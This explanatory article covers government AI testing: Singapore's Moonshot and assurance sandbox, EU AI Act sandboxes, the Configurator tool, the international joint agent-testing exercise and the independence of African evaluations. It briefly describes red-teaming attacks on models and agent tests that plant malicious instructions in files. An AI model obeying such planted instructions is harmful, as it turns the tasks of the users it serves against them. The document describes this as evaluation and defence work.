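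The federal government has a separate, voluntary framework for testing AI. It declined to give key documents about the framework to the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, despite a September agreement that followed a lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Singapore's toolkit and assurance sandbox

Moonshot is free software from the AI Verify Foundation, which a Singaporean government agency set up. Like Inspect, it runs benchmarks and attacks on language models. Anyone can install it on their own machines, so the foundation doesn't control which systems users test or whether they publish bad results. Singapore's AI Safety Institute has used Moonshot to run tests for other countries.

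The assurance sandbox, which grew out of a 2025 pilot, is an arrangement between organisations, like a regulatory sandbox. A company that has built AI into a product works with a specialist firm to test the whole application. This is useful because the same model may be safe in one product and leak private data in another. But each pair designs tests for a single product, so the results don't produce a ranking.

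An older toolkit from the same foundation, AI Verify, combines automatic tests with checks on how a company manages its AI. In *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator*, Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues (2026) consider it the existing tool closest in purpose to what European regulators will need, but they criticize it for having no documented way to bring in results from other tools. Regulators would often have to do this because no single tool covers everything in the EU's AI Act.

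### What happens in an EU regulatory sandbox

A company joins an EU regulatory sandbox voluntarily, usually before it puts its system on the market. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, it first agrees a plan with the authority that runs the sandbox, setting out the aims, conditions, methods and timetable. The authority then supervises the work, explains what the law requires and can stop a test if there is no adequate way to reduce a serious risk. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith does not face administrative fines under the Act, but remains liable for harm to others.

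At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did, the results and what both sides learned. The company can use the report as evidence in a later conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before sale, but the report doesn't replace that check. The public can see the report only if the company and the authority both agree.

Each member state must have at least one such sandbox by August 2027. A 2026 amendment extended the original deadline by a year. The core activities are free for start-ups and small companies.

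A company can go through the process without any technical test, because some authorities may concentrate on legal advice. An authority that wants tests can't look up the required score because, as Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lost in Vagueness*, the Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but sets no metrics or thresholds for robustness. They argue that the right measure depends on the use. A filter that selects videos for children should rarely let a harmful one through, even if it rejects many good ones. A shop that wants to detect theft may accept many false alarms to miss fewer thieves.

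### Joining the legal process to technical tests

The Assessment Sandbox Configurator is open-source software that tries to connect this legal process to technical testing. Buscemi and colleagues, most of them at the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology, designed it to assemble a separate test environment for each case:

1. The user fills in a form about the system, and a language model turns the answers into a standard profile.
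2. A technical tester chooses tests from a catalogue in consultation with the company. The authority can insist on a minimum set.
3. The user decides which results each group can see, since a lawyer and an engineer need different information.
4. The software runs the tests and converts the results to a common format.
5. It writes reports for different readers, which the authority can attach to its exit report.

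The common format matters because the EU wants to learn from many sandboxes together. If one country records the share of attacks a system resisted and another records only "passed", nobody can combine their results. But a common format doesn't make different tests equivalent. Two systems can both score 80% in the same database even though one faced much easier questions.

The company's influence over the choice of tests is a more serious problem. Without reporting anything false, the company could make a system look good by leaving out the tests the system would fail. The Configurator lists the chosen tests in the report, so an authority that knows which tests to expect can see which are missing. Buscemi and colleagues do not settle who should make the final choice.

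The software can also run entirely on the company's own machines, which may be the only option for a hospital with confidential records. The authority then needs assurance that nobody changed the results afterwards, so the Configurator keeps a log and summarises all its entries in a single published hash, which exposes any later change. This protects the record of a test, but it can't show that the company tested the right system.

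So far, the researchers have tried the software in one pilot, with an Italian start-up's assistant for writing data-protection assessments. In the first test, the assistant was vulnerable to what they call a "non-trivial proportion" of attacks. The company added protections and the assistant did better in a second run, though the researchers give no figures for the improvement. Because the company had seen the first results before adding the protections, new attacks would have made the second test stronger. The results became an appendix to the official exit report.

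The pilot left most of the process untested. The team ran both of its tests outside the Configurator and imported the results, so the pilot used only the common format, the dashboard and the reports, not the form, the software that runs the tests or the secure log. A project consortium acted as the national authority. The catalogue has only ten sets of tests, all written or maintained by the project's own team, and the language model that writes the profile has sometimes put a system in the wrong sector. The pilot shows that an exit report can present technical results in a usable form, but it doesn't show that a regulator could rely on the whole system.

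### What the agent exercise taught

National institutes have also tested models together. Their international network has published three joint exercises: a pilot in November 2024, a test of languages and hacking in February 2025, and a test of agents in July 2025. In the agent exercise, Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity.

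Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the exercise was mainly meant to improve testing methods. They don't name the models used in the fraud and leakage part. The datasets for that part contain 158 tasks in total. Two models worked on the tasks as agents, in English and eight other languages, so running every task once per language with both models would produce 2,844 transcripts. Two more models judged the transcripts, and human annotators checked them.

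The organisers first had to turn tests for chatbots into tests for agents. They changed questions such as "how can I do this" into instructions such as "do this for me", and gave the agent tools. All the tools were simulated, so an agent could appear to send money without affecting anyone. This made the tests less realistic but avoided accidents like the one on Britain's cyber range a year later. In some of the original datasets, a language model had simulated the tools. The organisers replaced it with handwritten code, because tools whose output varied each time would have made the languages hard to compare.

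They also had to define safe behaviour separately for different situations. An agent passes by refusing a malicious request, but fails if it refuses a harmless task just because a file contains a malicious instruction. It should ignore the instruction and continue the task. If a request is ambiguous, the agent can pass by asking for clarification.

These definitions don't fully separate safety from competence. In the ambiguous tasks, an agent also fails if it can't operate its tools, so a model that understands Telugu poorly may look unsafe when it is only incapable. The pass rate adds to the problem because it divides by all tasks, including those annotators couldn't assess. If an agent passes 60 tasks, fails 20 and has technical failures in another 20, its published pass rate is 60%, but it passed 75% of the tasks that annotators could assess.

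The automatic judges were unreliable too. Depending on the judge, their verdicts differed from those of human annotators in 15–41% of cases, mostly over whether the agent had passed. Random pass/fail verdicts would differ about 50% of the time. In most risk categories, disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. One judge officially supported only English, which probably added to the disagreement. The annotators could also see the judges' verdicts while they worked, so some may have agreed with verdicts they would otherwise have rejected. If so, the true disagreement was even higher.

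In the earlier language exercise, disagreement was highest for Japanese, at 18.9%. Long records of an agent's actions may be harder to judge than chat answers, but the two exercises used different tasks and judges, so they don't prove it. Before relying on an automatic judge, an institute planning a similar test should have people label some transcripts in each language without seeing the judge's verdicts.

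### Designing a test without controlling the machines

Kenya's institute wrote ten of the fraud tasks, translated material into Kiswahili and analysed the results, but Singapore ran those tasks on Moonshot and supplied the scoring method. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to distinguish two kinds of control. Design authority means deciding what to test, what counts as harm and how to score it. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computers, data, funding and access to models that the test needs.

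They examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and graded how independent the African participants were.

| Who controlled the design | Who controlled the infrastructure | Projects | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside institutions | Outside institutions | The joint language exercise; two medical studies | None in the exercise; not graded in the studies |
| Shared | Outside institutions | Kenya's part in the agent exercise | Minimal |
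| African teams | Outside institutions | Uhura, AfroBench, IrokoBench | Partial |
| African teams | Partly African teams | InkubaLM | Partial |
| African teams | African teams | Sunbird, SAfriSenti | High |
| African teams | None needed | Two reviews that ran no models | Over their own analysis only |

Teams that designed a test without controlling its infrastructure were at most partly independent. In Uhura, for example, African researchers translated two benchmarks into six languages and published their own findings. But they tested the models through companies' online services, partly with free credits from OpenAI, where several of the authors worked. If the companies had withdrawn access, the team couldn't have repeated the test on the next model.

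The South African team behind SAfriSenti had much less money but more control. With no specific funding, it collected over 115,000 tweets in five languages and used university computers and paid cloud services. Volunteers labelled the tweets, which limited the project's size, but no outside provider or funder could dictate what the team published.

Lack of hardware isn't always the obstacle. One of the medical studies, led from Barcelona, used ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries and ran on a single ordinary graphics card. The study credits its African co-authors with collecting images but records no role for them in the design or analysis. More computers at the hospitals wouldn't necessarily have changed that.

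To check whether this pattern was specific to Africa, Adan and colleagues recorded the roles of all ten member institutes in the three joint exercises. Institutes that led an exercise also ran models in it. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran tests in at least one exercise without leading any. Canada and Kenya have no documented runs. Canada is rich, so national income alone doesn't explain who runs the tests.

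The study relies on published documents, which may describe the leaders' work in more detail than everyone else's. A role may be missing only because nobody wrote it down. The documents also don't show whether Canada and Kenya wanted to run models or were happy to specialise. The twelve projects aren't a representative sample, and Kenya's work in two of the joint exercises counts in both halves of the study.

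The central finding is also partly true by definition, as the researchers acknowledge. They treat the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence, so a team without control of the machines could hardly get the top grade for independence. Some of the grading is debatable. A charitable grant counts as full control because the funder can't withdraw it at will during the funded period, but Sunbird's work could still end when its grant does. Under the rules, credits from a technology company count as partial control, yet the table lists AfroBench, which ran on such credits, as externally controlled. Changing that grade wouldn't affect the main pattern, since AfroBench's independence would still be partial.

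The distinction is also useful outside Africa. A US agency can write its own questions for the models on USAi, but GSA decided which models it could test, as did the president for a month in 2026. In AITE, NIST controls the testbed and scoring but depends on developers to hand over their models.

Adan and colleagues recommend that everyone in a joint exercise get direct access to the models and lead at least one group of tasks, including the scoring. They also recommend that participants be free to publish separately and to keep using the tools they helped build. Keeping the tools may matter most to a small institute, because it could then repeat the test when a new model comes out. None of the twelve projects has the permanent computing and staff to do that. Kenya's institute has a lasting team and mandate but no documented computers of its own. The cost of providing them would depend on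 the test. Sunbird's study of speech recognition needed only about 20 hours of processing on high-end chips, while a long test of agents could need far more.
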